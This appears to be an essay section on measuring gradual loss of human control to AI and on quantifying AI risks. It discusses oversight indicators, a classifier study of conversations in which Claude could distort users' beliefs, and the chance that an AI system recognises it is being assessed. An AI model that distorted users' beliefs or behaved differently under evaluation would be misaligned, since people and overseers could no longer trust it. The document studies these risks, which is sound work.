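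A team may stop looking once it finds one neat chain, although many routes could lead to the same ending. It could instead build ten chains and look for decisions that recur. If a hiring freeze appears in eight of them and a particular software contract in two, the hiring freeze deserves attention first, though the count partly reflects what the team found easy to imagine. Backcasting is much less useful when no decision mattered by itself. If millions of people gradually come to prefer an AI companion's advice to their friends', there is no business case to go back and correct.

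### What could governments count?

Researchers have begun to propose indicators. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures for the economy, culture and politics. Their cultural proposals include testing how well AI can move people emotionally, write persuasively or create new ideologies. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, proposes five signs that institutions are losing the capacity to question AI. Some could be turned into statistics fairly easily, but all have gaps.

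| Possible indicator | Proposed by | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | Kulveit and colleagues | A director who accepts every AI proposal may still count as the decision-maker |
| AI spending that nobody supervises | Kulveit and colleagues | A supervisor may approve each purchase without understanding their combined effect |
| Complexity of legislation | Kulveit and colleagues | Laws grow for other reasons, and AI can help people understand long ones |
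| Gap between human and AI decision times | Sahoo | The gap widens whenever software gets faster, even if people lose nothing |
| How long experts stay in prevention jobs | Sahoo | Pay and reorganisations also affect it |
| How often people challenge AI recommendations | Sahoo | Fewer challenges may mean better recommendations, or that people have given up |

Sahoo also suggests tracking two things that would be harder to quantify: whether institutions can coordinate without AI, and whether policy drifts towards aims the public never endorsed.

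A government could start by tracking human review of automated decisions, which many offices already log. The share of decisions that reviewers overturn is more informative than the number they approve, but if that share falls from 10% to 2%, the software may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking.

Managers could tell these apart by planting errors. Airports similarly insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans to check that screeners are paying attention. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors, the catch rate is 80% with a standard error of 4 percentage points, and planting 400 errors would reduce that to 2. The test doesn't measure influence over the rules, because reviewers might catch every wrongly calculated payment and still have no say in who qualifies for one.

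Managers would also need to prepare the correct answers without the software's help. *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) models a loop in which people learn from AI and AI learns from what people write. In the model, AI output can become more like human writing while becoming less accurate. A government that saw reviewers and software agree more each year might take this as a sign of accuracy when both were increasingly making the same errors.

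### Scoring influence

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) tries to define the loss of human influence using a score from 0 (no meaningful human agency) to 1 (strong human influence). The paper acknowledges that the score does not show how influence is distributed or which decisions people can still contest. A country where a hundred people direct everything could get the same score as one where millions share control. The paper also counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and any realistic means of regaining it, since they can keep formal authority after losing real influence.

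Governments could measure the means of recovery separately. For example, a benefits office could switch its software off for one day a year and count how many claims staff complete. If they completed 60% of the usual number in 2028 and 20% in 2035, the drop would be a clear warning, even if every other figure had improved. The drill would cost money and annoy claimants, so a finance department would probably try to cancel it.

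*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines an index for one person with an AI adviser:

Disₜ = V_alone − E[Vₜ]

V_alone is how well the person could do with no adviser, judged by the values they started with. E[Vₜ] is the expected result of their behavior at time *t* with the adviser, judged by the same values. If someone could have reached 70 alone and now reaches 60, the index is 10. If the adviser helps them reach 85, it is −15. Keeping these values fixed prevents an AI system from improving the score by changing what the person wants, but the index would also count some genuine changes of mind as losses. Once almost everyone uses an adviser, it becomes hard to find out how well people would do alone.

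How planners define degradation determines what a long record can show them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that commanders might cede authority to AI before anyone detected the small losses of control that led to it. It suggests following military systems over time, but says researchers first need a formal framework that clearly defines loss of control.

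### What 1.5 million conversations show

The largest published measurement so far, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), concerns individuals. It used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, from one week in December 2025, for those that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their own values. Among severe cases, potential for distorted beliefs was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software development.

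Signs that the harm had actually happened were much rarer. About 0.048% of conversations showed users acting on distorted beliefs, and 0.018% showed users regretting something they had done on the AI's advice, such as sending a message it had drafted. These are probably underestimates, because few people return to a chatbot to say they regret listening to it.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for a trend over time, which is more relevant to slow degradation. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so they used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose over that period and jumped around June 2025. The mix of users who rate conversations may have changed, and these users differ from those who don't. A shift towards riskier topics explains only part of the rise, because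 the rates also increased within those topics. Signs of actual harm rose that summer but fell by the end of the period.

Users gave these conversations more favourable ratings than usual, so a company that tracked only satisfaction would have seen good news.

This is much better evidence than an invented index, but it covers only single conversations at one company, and it doesn't measure a gradual loss of control over institutions. Sharma and colleagues don't count deference or lost skills as harmful in themselves. If everyone received accurate advice that suited their values, the rate could be zero even in a country where nobody could overrule the courts' software. The data problem may also be common, and someone who wants to compare 2035 with 2025 will need records that companies are deleting now.

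### How long can noise hide a decline?

Measurement error delays an alarm even when the baseline is fixed. Suppose the invented index of human influence starts at 100 and falls by 3% a year, and each reading has a standard error of 4 points. Officials sound the alarm when a reading is two standard errors below the baseline, at 92. The index falls to about 97, 94 and then 91, so it crosses that threshold only in year three. Even then, the chance of an alarm that year is only slightly above 50%, because an upward error could keep the reading above 92.

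Less precise measures take longer to show the decline. With a standard error of 8 points, the index passes the alarm threshold in year six, and with 10 points, in year eight. Uncertainty about the baseline adds delay too. If the original 100 also had a standard error of 4 points, the threshold would have to be about 11 points below 100, and the index would reach it in year four.

Officials could sound the alarm at a smaller fall, but they would get more false alarms. Even with a threshold of two standard errors, an index that wasn't falling would have a 2.3% chance of setting off the alarm each year, and about a 37% chance of doing so at least once in 20 years. It therefore makes sense for the alarm to start a review rather than an automatic ban. A review does little harm if nothing is wrong, and officials can agree in advance who will conduct it and when ministers must reply, much as they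 do with the triggers in adaptive pathways.

Britain already does this for greenhouse gases. The Climate Change Act 2008 compares emissions with a mostly 1990 baseline and sets limits for five-year periods. An independent committee reports to Parliament every year, and the government has to respond. A similar law for AI could require an annual report on human review in courts, tax and benefits. It would be weaker, because the meaning of "human review" could change as departments reorganised their work, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same every year. The committee would need the power to keep using the old definition alongside any new one.

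### Drawing the feedback

Indicators show that something is changing but not why. Causal-loop diagrams use arrows to show which factors increase or reduce others. In a reinforcing loop, a change leads to further change in the same direction, while a balancing loop counteracts it. System-dynamics models, which Jay Forrester developed at MIT in the 1950s, add numbers to such diagrams and calculate how the factors change over time.

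The Chronic Risks Analysis contains diagrams of this sort. The UK Government notes in the chapter on AI that technology companies tend to own the most advanced AI, which concentrates their power further, and in a separate chapter on those companies that their dominance gives them more money to develop AI. These two effects form a reinforcing loop, but readers have to combine two diagrams to see it. The government also counts the connections between risks. Dominance by technology companies affects 19 other risks and vulnerabilities, but only two chronic risks affect it, so the government concludes that this dominance needs measures aimed at it directly. These counts are useful, but they treat weak and strong effects the same.

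A large diagram can also be too complicated to act on. In 2007, the UK government's Foresight programme published a map of the causes of obesity that linked more than 100 factors. The map became well known, but adult obesity in England kept rising.

Sahoo uses numbers to model a loop between delegation and human capacity. If *C* is an institution's capacity to question AI and *D* is the share of decisions it delegates, then

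Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ × (1 − δDₜ − α)

where δ is the loss from delegation and α is a further loss that applies only when people don't use their skills. Falling capacity then leads to more delegation. Sahoo's main estimates are 8% a year for δ and 9% for α, so an institution that delegated everything would lose 17% of its remaining capacity each year. In this version, institutions reach a point where recovery is no longer practical after 15 to 20 years. With slower rates of 3% and 2% it takes 40 to 50 years, and with 15% for both it takes eight to 12.

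Sahoo argues that only the timing varies, since all three versions reach that point. But under the published equation, capacity can only fall or stay level, whatever numbers someone chooses. If staff training restored 5% of the missing capacity each year, an institution that delegated everything in the slow version would settle at 50% of its original capacity, where losses and gains balance, instead of falling towards zero. Whether an institution recovers depends on a factor that the equation leaves out. Jedlička similarly criticises another model, in which AI reaches a technological singularity by improving itself, for leaving out any outside disruption except limited resources.

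The evidence for Sahoo's model is also weak. One source for the loss rate is a 1989 work that supposedly tracked the privatisation of UK prisons, but the first privately run prison in modern Britain opened in 1992. Sahoo also tests the model against historical US data, reporting that federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 (86% of all federal spending) to $92 billion in 2024 (52%). But the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, so $150 billion was nearer 5%. Planners should not take dates from this model, but it does identify something worth measuring, namely how quickly officials lose a skill after they stop using it.

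### Warning signs borrowed from ecology

Ecologists have looked for signs that a system is close to collapse even when they have no good model of it. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, reviews these signs. A clear lake can absorb fertiliser from nearby farms for years, then suddenly turn murky. As it approaches that tipping point, it takes longer to recover from small disturbances such as a storm. Each reading therefore resembles the previous one more closely, while the readings as a whole vary more widely.

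Suppose that at each reading, a lake's distance from its normal state is *a* times the previous distance plus a random shock. If the shocks have variance σ², the readings have variance σ²/(1 − *a*²). That is about 1.3σ² when the lake recovers quickly (*a* = 0.5) and about 5.3σ² when it recovers slowly (*a* = 0.9). Slower recovery makes the variance about four times as large, even though the shocks are no larger.

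Stephen Carpenter and colleagues tested the idea in Wisconsin by gradually adding predatory fish to a lake. They took frequent readings and compared them with those from a similar lake nearby that they left alone. In 2011, they reported that warning signals had appeared more than a year before the lake's food web finished changing.

Governments rarely have either. With 20 annual readings, an estimate of *a* would have a standard error of about 0.2, too large to distinguish 0.5 from 0.7 reliably. There is also no Britain without AI to use as a comparison. The signals apply only to some kinds of collapse. A steady 3% decline has no tipping point to detect, and a large enough shock, such as the cyberattack in Kasirzadeh's scenario, could bring down a society that was not particularly close to a tipping point.

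Societies also respond in ways that lakes don't. If a government subsidises employers whenever AI threatens jobs, unemployment may vary less while workers become more dependent on the subsidy. An analyst who treats wider swings in unemployment as a warning sign would think the economy was becoming safer.

Measuring recovery directly may work better. The benefits office could record how long it takes to clear the backlog after each software failure. If the time rose from two days to five and then to twelve, managers would have good reason to worry, whether or not a tipping point existed.

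### Has the Chronic Risks Analysis led to action?

The UK Government published the Chronic Risks Analysis in July 2025 as its first dedicated assessment of medium- and long-term risks. The Chronic Risks Analysis describes conventional assessments based on probability as less effective for risks that persist and affect whole systems. It draws on evidence tested with officials and academics, uses existing government scenarios or new workshops to explore the future, and then maps how the risks affect one another.

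The chapter on AI covers biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks, the possible design of biological weapons, and a potential arms race between countries. It also describes large benefits for productivity and medicine. The UK Government warns that automation could reduce income tax receipts and says monitoring AI's effect on employment is crucial. But the chapter doesn't specify an indicator to monitor, a level that would require action, or a department to do the monitoring. It also doesn't discuss people gradually losing influence over institutions. Its three examples of existing measures are a laboratory for AI in the health service, a laboratory for AI security research, and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. None of these, as described, would track that loss of influence.

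In its Resilience Action Plan, the UK Government (2025) said it usually deals with chronic risks by changing policy, not through emergency responses, and promised guidance to help local areas use the analysis. The Cabinet Office's progress report a year later, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), describes the analysis in one paragraph but lists no resulting action and does not mention the local guidance. Departments may have used the analysis in ordinary policy work that a resilience report would not cover, but there is little public evidence of this.

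The government has done more about other risks in the same report. Each acute risk in the national assessment has a lead department. After an assessment of collapsing ecosystems, the government commissioned three years of research into indicators and early-warning systems. The Cabinet Office shows that the government can build this kind of monitoring for a slow problem, but it says only that it continues to explore the challenges of AI's effects on jobs and trust.

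Policymakers' duty to consider chronic risks has become somewhat firmer. In *Climate Change*, a written answer to Parliament, Jarvis (2025) said that they were "encouraged" to consider these risks whenever they updated the national register. The guide to the 2026 register made this a requirement.

### Why do known problems go unaddressed?

In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2020), the political scientists Arjen Boin, Magnus Ekengren and Mark Rhinard call such problems creeping crises, meaning threats to shared values or essential systems that develop over time and across places. Smaller events give warning of the threat, public attention rises and falls, and the authorities respond only partly or inadequately. Ignorance is therefore not the main obstacle. Alexander Fleming warned in 1945 that bacteria could become resistant to penicillin, and governments are still struggling with antibiotic resistance.

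Britain's Post Office scandal followed this pattern with ordinary software. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, largely because a faulty accounting system showed money missing. *Computer Weekly* reported on the problem in 2009, and a High Court judge found serious faults in the system in 2019. Parliament did not overturn most of the convictions until 2024, months after a television drama made the victims famous. Better indicators might have exposed the errors sooner, but the evidence was public for years while most of the victims waited for redress.

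Ministers have understandable reasons to wait. Suppose that keeping trained caseworkers costs £5 million a year and avoids a £90 million problem nine years later. The government would save £45 million overall, but a minister in office for two years would spend £10 million and see no benefit. Sahoo argues that institutions come to reward visible crisis response, then lose the experts who could have prevented the crisis. Sahoo proposes constitutionally protected budgets for prevention, which only a supermajority could change. That would help with the minister's incentives, but it would also reduce voters' control over spending, even though the policy is meant to preserve human influence.

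Clear responsibility may be easier to arrange. The case studies in the OECD's *Strengthening national systems for managing emerging critical risks* suggest that risks may not get enough attention when ownership is unclear or dispersed. The Workforce Development Trust's *Lead the identification and management of systemic and chronic risks* (2026), a British professional standard, gives senior resilience staff the harder task of arranging shared ownership of risks that don't belong to one organisation while keeping accountability clear. They must also try to stop short-term priorities from crowding out long-term investment. These aims are sensible, but a professional standard can't give a local resilience officer authority over the tax office's software.

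The government could make one department responsible for the measurement, even if many others had to act on the results. It plans to publish a new Chronic Risks Analysis before this Parliament ends, which must happen by 2029, and that analysis could include the first baseline for human review in public services. If officials wait until then to start collecting data, the baseline won't include whatever people have already lost.

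## What is lost when scenarios stay in words, and can numbers help?

A scenario in words can show how an AI-assisted attack might close a hospital and which official would have to respond, but it gives a minister no way to judge how likely the attack is, how much harm it would do, or whether £10 million would do more good in hospitals or in the electricity grid. People also read the same words differently. In 1951, US intelligence analysts agreed to call an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

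Regulators also have trouble enforcing a limit that is defined only in words. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 22 experts, criticises phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which describe the point at which AI would help someone make a biological weapon. The danger is real, but two assessors could disagree about whether an AI system has reached that point. The US aviation regulator instead requires that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can compare a design with that number, and a second team can check their work.

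### Weights that nobody chose

Planners who decline to give probabilities still give some futures more influence than others. In the invented example of three AI policies, A (few rules) scores 10, 6 and 1 under slow progress, steady progress and take-off, while C (light rules that ministers can tighten) scores 8, 7 and 3. If officials count each future once, C averages 6.0 and A averages 5.7.

Now suppose the planners write two more slow-progress scenarios, one about a shortage of chips and one about a shortage of money, and each policy scores the same in these as it did in the first slow scenario. With three slow futures out of five, A averages 37/5 = 7.4 and C averages 34/5 = 6.8, so A wins, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI. One extra slow scenario would have reversed the result.

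Stating the weights would make this choice visible. If steady progress and take-off share the remaining weight equally, A overtakes C once slow progress has more than about 43% of the total. Ministers could then debate whether slow progress deserves that much weight, which is a better question than how many stories to write.

The US government wrote the National Planning Scenarios, a set of 15 emergencies, in the years after the attacks of September 2001. Twelve concerned terrorism, and the other three were an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane. Officials used the set to work out which emergency capabilities the country needed. If they had ranked capabilities by the share of scenarios in which each one helped, a capability useful only against terrorism could have scored 80%, while one useful only in the other three emergencies could have scored at most 20%.

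Mengesha and colleagues argue that the set skewed the capability list towards terrorism for years. They don't estimate how much a more balanced set would have changed the list. The change may be small for general capabilities such as emergency communications, which help after a bomb or a hurricane, and larger for specialised ones such as detecting radioactive material.

Their own pilot has a milder version of the problem. It spreads its 28 AI crises over four classes of threat, so each class has roughly a quarter of the influence on the ranking, though nobody has argued that the four are equally likely. The researchers acknowledge this but point out that adding weights would bring back the forecasting problem they wanted to avoid. A sensible compromise is to try several sets of weights and report which rankings hold across them, which takes little extra work once the ratings exist.

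### From a scenario to a yearly loss

SaferAI, a research group that works on AI risk management, published three papers in December 2025 on combining scenarios with numerical estimates. The most general, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), argues that both are needed, because people who estimate without scenarios tend to measure whatever is easy to measure, and people who write scenarios without estimates can't compare a risk with the cost of reducing it. Nuclear engineers combined the two in the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke possible accidents into chains of smaller failures and gave each failure a probability. The workshop report by Jackson and colleagues reaches much the same conclusion as the SaferAI papers, but several SaferAI researchers helped write it, so it isn't independent support.

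Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out a six-step method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They developed it for cyberattacks, where records of past damage are better than for most AI risks.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose scenarios | Lists of attackers, targets and types of attack, which give up to 560 combinations | A small, varied set of scenarios |
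| 2. Break each one down | The scenario and a catalogue of hacking techniques | Number of attackers, attacks per attacker, chance of success at each stage, damage per success |
| 3. Estimate the risk without AI | Incident reports, past attack rates and an expert's review | A starting value for each factor |
| 4. Choose indicators of AI ability | Published tests of AI systems | One relevant test for each factor |
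| 5. Estimate what AI changes | Experts' judgements about an AI system with a given test result | A new value for each factor, with a range |
| 6. Combine the estimates | All the ranges | A spread of possible yearly losses, with and without AI |

In an invented scenario, criminals lock the files of small companies and demand a ransom. Without AI, 40 groups each make 25 attempts a year. They get into the company's network in 40% of attempts, spread through it in 50% of those cases, and lock the files before anyone stops them in 50% of the cases where they spread. Multiplying these rates gives each attempt a 10% chance of success.

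In the fifth step, experts suppose that one particular test task is the hardest an AI system can reliably solve. They then estimate how each factor would change if criminals had that system. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which lets the team read off an estimate for a more capable system later. Suppose that for today's AI they raise the chances at the first two stages to 50% and 60%, so the overall chance of success becomes 15%, and also change the other factors:

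| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 40 | 50 | 1.25 |
| Attempts per group each year | 25 | 40 | 1.6 |
| Chance of success | 10% | 15% | 1.5 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 | 1.25 |
| Expected yearly loss | $20 million | $75 million | 3.75 |

None of the four factors doubles, but the expected loss nearly quadruples. A reader of the verbal scenario could easily miss this because each change sounds modest.

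The experts give ranges as well as best guesses, and the ranges can change the result. If the fitted range for attempts per group runs from 20 to 120 with a peak at 40, the method's formula for the average is (20 + 4 × 40 + 120)/6 = 50. The average is higher than the best guess because the range extends further above 40 than below it. A computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. This produces a distribution of losses, from which one can make statements such as "there is a 10% chance that losses exceed $200 million".

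Officials can use such figures to rank spending. Suppose one $10 million programme would cut the chance of success from 15% to 10%, and another at the same price would cut the damage per success from $250,000 to $220,000. The first would save $25 million a year and the second $9 million. A regulator could also compare the distribution with a limit set in advance.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios. In seven of them, the AI systems then available raised the estimated risk. The increase came from more attackers, more attempts, a higher chance of success and greater damage, in proportions that varied between scenarios. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet. They published the figures partly so that other experts can point out which ones they think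 are wrong, which is much harder to do with a word like "significant".

Some of the predictions can also be checked. One of the models implies that a type of ransomware attack will rise substantially once AI can solve every task in one of the tests, and the researchers expect security companies to be able to see the rise. If it did not appear, the researchers would have to revisit their assumptions. A purely verbal scenario could not be checked in this way, though a clear result would still be hard to get because criminals' tools and companies' defences are changing at the same time.

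### Who supplies the numbers?

Few experts know both AI and the danger being studied. SaferAI's researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the nine-scenario study, and nine agreed to take part. For a single scenario, each expert assessed ten factors at five levels of AI ability. They gave a best guess, a low value, a high value and their confidence in the range for each of the 50 combinations, so each round required 200 numbers from each person, along with reasons. Experienced forecasters led a discussion between the two rounds. The whole process can take up to a month of part-time work for one scenario, and the team used language models to estimate the effect of AI in the other eight.

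The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues would also take a lot of time. At five minutes a cell, one rater would need about 150 hours, or four working weeks, to fill in the full 65-by-28 matrix, and a second rater would need the same. The team suggests giving each person only part of the matrix, with enough overlap to check whether raters agree.

Raters also have to use the scales the same way. When the pilot team rated a capability, it assumed that the government lacked the capabilities needed before it and had those needed after it. Someone rating an order to cut off a rogue AI system would therefore assume poor detection and good clean-up. Another team might assume good detection and rate the same order as more effective, even if it agreed about everything else. It would have to know the pilot team's convention to reproduce the results.

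The nine cybersecurity experts used their ranges inconsistently. An expert who disagrees strongly with equally well-informed colleagues should probably give a wide range, but the correlation between the width of an expert's ranges and their distance from the group varied from 0.08, almost no relationship, to 0.8. A range of 10% to 30% might therefore reflect real doubt in one expert and habit in another, but the simulation treats both the same way. One expert also gave a value three times lower than the figure for attacks without AI, apparently because they overlooked that figure.

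One check on the starting values was encouraging. Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities, and the reasons given for them, before sending all 12 to an expert reviewer, who objected to the three false ones. The test involved only one reviewer, but it shows that a specialist can catch bad numbers where there is a record of past attacks. No such record exists for estimates of what future AI will change.

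The numbers also go out of date. The nine-scenario study based its picture of the best available AI on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o3, which newer systems have since overtaken. The team can read off estimates for better systems only until AI solves the hardest task in the test. After that, the team will need a new test and new judgements. Estimating the risk without AI will also become harder as criminals use AI routinely. Workshop participants wanted teams to update their estimates after important changes, such as the release of a much more capable system, but worried that the field lacked the money and people to keep up.

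### Can language models replace the experts?

Language models could fill in thousands of cells in an afternoon. Mengesha and colleagues tried using them as raters but report no results. They say that researchers must first check such ratings against experts' judgements.

SaferAI's researchers did make that comparison for one scenario, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five security experts with different backgrounds. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower, by as much as 70%. Because the method multiplies quantities, modest gaps can compound. If the number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage were each 30% too low, the total would be 66% too low (1 − 0.7³).

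The humans, rather than the language model, may have been wrong. The model was more doubtful that success in hacking competitions would carry over to real attacks, which is reasonable. In an earlier test, its estimates closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts. But the two groups had disagreed, so the match is not strong evidence of accuracy.

The five simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did. This is weak evidence that they were right, since all five came from the same language model and probably shared its errors. Jackson and colleagues add that using AI to estimate the danger of AI is somewhat circular, especially if a future system can tell that it is taking part in an assessment. Ministers may also find it hard to defend a decision based on a language model's opinion, even if its forecasts are as good as a person's. For now, language models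 seem most useful for finding cells where a human rating looks odd and should be checked again.

### Pricing disasters that haven't happened

Insurers already estimate the cost of imaginary disasters. In 2024 the US Treasury, which runs a terrorism insurance programme, sent insurers a scenario about a car bomb in central Atlanta. The bomb contains 100 pounds of TNT and a large amount of radioactive caesium, and the wind carries the contamination about 10 kilometres. The insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. The scenario specifies the street corner, the time of day and the wind speed, so every company estimates losses from the same event.

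*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a regular exercise of this kind for AI. An agency would write a detailed account of a catastrophe, and a separate group of underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers, would estimate how often it would happen and how much it would cost. The agency would combine their figures with estimates for disasters that have already happened, publish the story and the updated total, then start on the next one. For example, if underwriters gave an attack a 0.1% chance each year and an average loss of $50 billion, it would add $50 million to the expected yearly loss.

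Better statistics cannot help anyone estimate the probability of an event they haven't thought of, and the proposal addresses this problem. An analyst who uses only past disasters gives every new kind of disaster a weight of zero. Carpenter and his co-authors also sensibly separate the writers, who have to imagine something alarming, from the underwriters, who are then freer to conclude that it will almost certainly never happen.

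However, details like the street corner and the weather make an attack easier for underwriters to price, but they may also make it seem more likely, as details can in any scenario. And if the agency wrote three similar accounts of a poison attack on the subway and the underwriters gave each a 0.1% chance, the expected loss would triple, even though the three might be versions of one risk. Tetlock's experts made this sort of mistake when they gave detailed outcomes probabilities that added up to 158%.

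Carpenter and his colleagues use a mathematical model to show that an analyst who ignores imagined disasters will underestimate the total risk. Their model allows for errors in the underwriters' loss estimates but assumes that these errors average out to zero. If underwriters consistently exaggerated AI disasters, the exercise could make the total less accurate. The researchers consider a version of this problem in which anxious underwriters lead a regulator to block AI that is safe enough to use. They accept that the loss estimates can't be checked against reality until a disaster happens.

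In August 2026, *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) urged the US government to run the exercise for the most severe AI risks. The terrorism programme is a good precedent for estimating losses, but not for estimating likelihood. The Treasury asked insurers about losses, which they can estimate from the buildings and workers they cover in Atlanta, and did not ask how likely the bomb was. Insurers have no comparable records for the chance that an AI system helps someone release a virus, so a first round that asked only about losses would be easier to defend.

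### False precision and missing harms

Critics of quantification object that invented probabilities look more reliable than they are. Suppose each of the four factors in the ransomware example is typically wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, the total is typically wrong by a factor of four, so the true figure could easily be $19 million or $300 million instead of $75 million. If all four errors went in the same direction, the total would be wrong by a factor of 16. A careful team would publish the whole range, but the minister's briefing may include only the $75 million estimate.

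Adding detail to a model doesn't necessarily help, because five uncertain quantities form ten pairs that might affect one another, and ten quantities form 45. Most current risk models treat the quantities as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose criminals are equally likely to make 1,000 attempts with a 5% success rate or 3,000 attempts with a 25% success rate. They would succeed either 50 or 750 times, which averages 400. Multiplying the average number of attempts by the average success rate gives 2,000 × 15% = 300. SaferAI's researchers draw all of an expert's values together, but this does not by itself correct the error, because the draws for each factor are still separate.

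A total that leaves out most scenarios is also a lower bound on the risk. This matters little to an official choosing which of two defences to buy first, but a regulator who compares the total with a safety limit could pass an AI system simply because nobody had modelled the most dangerous way to use it. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend deciding what a risk model is for before deciding whether it is good enough.

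Researchers also cannot check the largest estimates against experience, because that would require catastrophes, which the estimates are meant to help prevent. They can still test parts of the chain. For instance, they could predict how much an AI system will improve novices' results in a hacking exercise, publish the prediction, and then run a randomised trial. If they predicted a doubling and found a 10% improvement, they would have to revise that step before anyone relied on the total.

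The most serious objection is that nobody has found a way to count some harms. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse risks that build up over time, such as labour market disruption. The workshop report also excludes labour displacement. Carpenter and his co-authors divide risk into sudden jumps and slow changes, and deliberately ignore the slow changes. These limits are honest and sensible for researchers, but a government that adopted all three approaches would have figures for hacking, bioterrorism and other sudden disasters, and none for a gradual loss of influence over courts or benefits offices.

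A harm without a figure adds nothing to a total, so officials may treat it as zero. The law can reinforce this. California's SB-53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether AI could contribute to an event that causes more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A benefits system that nobody can overrule might never cause such an event. Researchers could put a price on losing the right to a human decision, perhaps by asking people how much they would pay to keep it, but the answers would depend on how rich people were and whether they had ever needed that right.

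### Between words and exact figures

Planners can make scenarios more systematic without estimating probabilities. One way is cross-impact balance analysis, a form of cross-impact analysis that Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006. Koessler and Schuett encourage AI companies to use cross-impact analysis, but they more strongly recommend the Delphi technique, in which experts make estimates over several rounds and see each other's answers.

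In a cross-impact balance analysis, experts score how strongly each feature of the world pushes every other feature in one direction, usually from −3 to +3. Here are invented scores for three features with two values each:

| If the world has | Push towards fast progress | Push towards weak cooperation | Push towards loose oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | – | +2 | −1 |
| Slow progress | – | −1 | +1 |
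| Weak cooperation | +2 | – | +2 |
| Strong cooperation | −2 | – | −2 |
| Loose oversight | +1 | +1 | – |
| Tight oversight | −1 | −1 | – |

A negative score is a push towards the opposite value. To test a world with fast progress, weak cooperation and tight oversight, planners add up the pushes on each feature. Fast progress and weak cooperation each get +2 − 1 = +1, so both fit. But the push towards loose oversight is also positive, at −1 + 2 = +1. Planners would reject this world because its own conditions would tend to loosen the tight oversight it assumes.

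Only two of the eight possible worlds pass the test. One has fast progress, weak cooperation and loose oversight, and the other has slow progress, strong cooperation and tight oversight. Crossing out impossible pairs, as the UK's Government Office for Science did, would have left all eight, because no pair of values here is impossible. The test can also include features such as public trust without assigning them a monetary value, and experts don't need to supply the rates of change that a system-dynamics model requires.

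The method also has clear limits. The scores show which worlds are consistent, but not how likely or harmful they are. Because the method adds the pushes, it can miss an effect that appears only when two conditions occur together. Results can also depend on a single judgement. If experts decided that fast progress would alarm the public and scored its push towards loose oversight at −3 instead of −1, the world with fast progress and loose oversight would fail the test, and the one with tight oversight would pass. The number of scores also grows quickly. Six features with five values each would need 750, because planners have to judge the influence in both directions.

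Ranges are a simpler compromise. Britain's National Risk Register places risks in broad bands of likelihood and impact, which Touzet and colleagues describe as semi-quantitative. Suppose experts agree only that an AI crisis has a 0.1% to 1% chance each year and would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. The expected loss is then between $10 million and $1 billion a year. Even a range this wide can settle some decisions. Anywhere in it, a safeguard that prevents half the loss is worth buying at $2 million a year but not at $600 million. At $100 million, the safeguard might or might not be worth it, so a ministry should pay for better estimates in cases like that.

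A government could also commission several risk models from teams that make different assumptions. One team might put the yearly damage from ransomware at $20 million and another at $300 million, yet both might find that better backups prevent more damage than staff training. The workshop participants thought this kind of agreement could matter more for decisions than the accuracy of the totals. The agreement is weaker evidence if the teams relied on the same experts or the same language model, and it doesn't help a regulator who needs to know whether the total is above a limit.

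For some harms, a fixed rule may be better than any estimate. Touzet and colleagues reviewed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine estimates of probability with requirements that apply however unlikely a failure seems. They doubt that developers can yet give such guarantees about how AI systems will behave, because nobody fully understands how they work. But a government can make firm rules about its own institutions. It could forbid a court from automating appeals unless enough trained staff remain to hear them without the software. Officials would still have to argue about how many staff are enough, but they wouldn't need to estimate the yearly cost of losing the ability to overrule a machine.
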